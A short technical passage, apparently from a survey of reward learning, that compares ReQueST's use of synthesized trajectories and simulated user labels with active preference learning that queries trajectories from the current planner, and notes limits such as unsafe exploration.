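All the labels in these experiments came from simulated users who knew the true reward. Real people may misjudge an invented trajectory, especially if it looks unnatural. The method also leaves some risk in training, because exploring to collect data for the dynamics model can lead the agent into unsafe states.

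El Hasnaouy and colleagues' active preference learning instead uses trajectories from the current planner. This directs people's effort to mistakes the planner makes, but the planner has to make them first, at least in simulation. With either method, an agent that has a value function must also retrain it on the new labels. ReQueST's agents had no value function to retrain, because they planned by pure search over the finished reward model.
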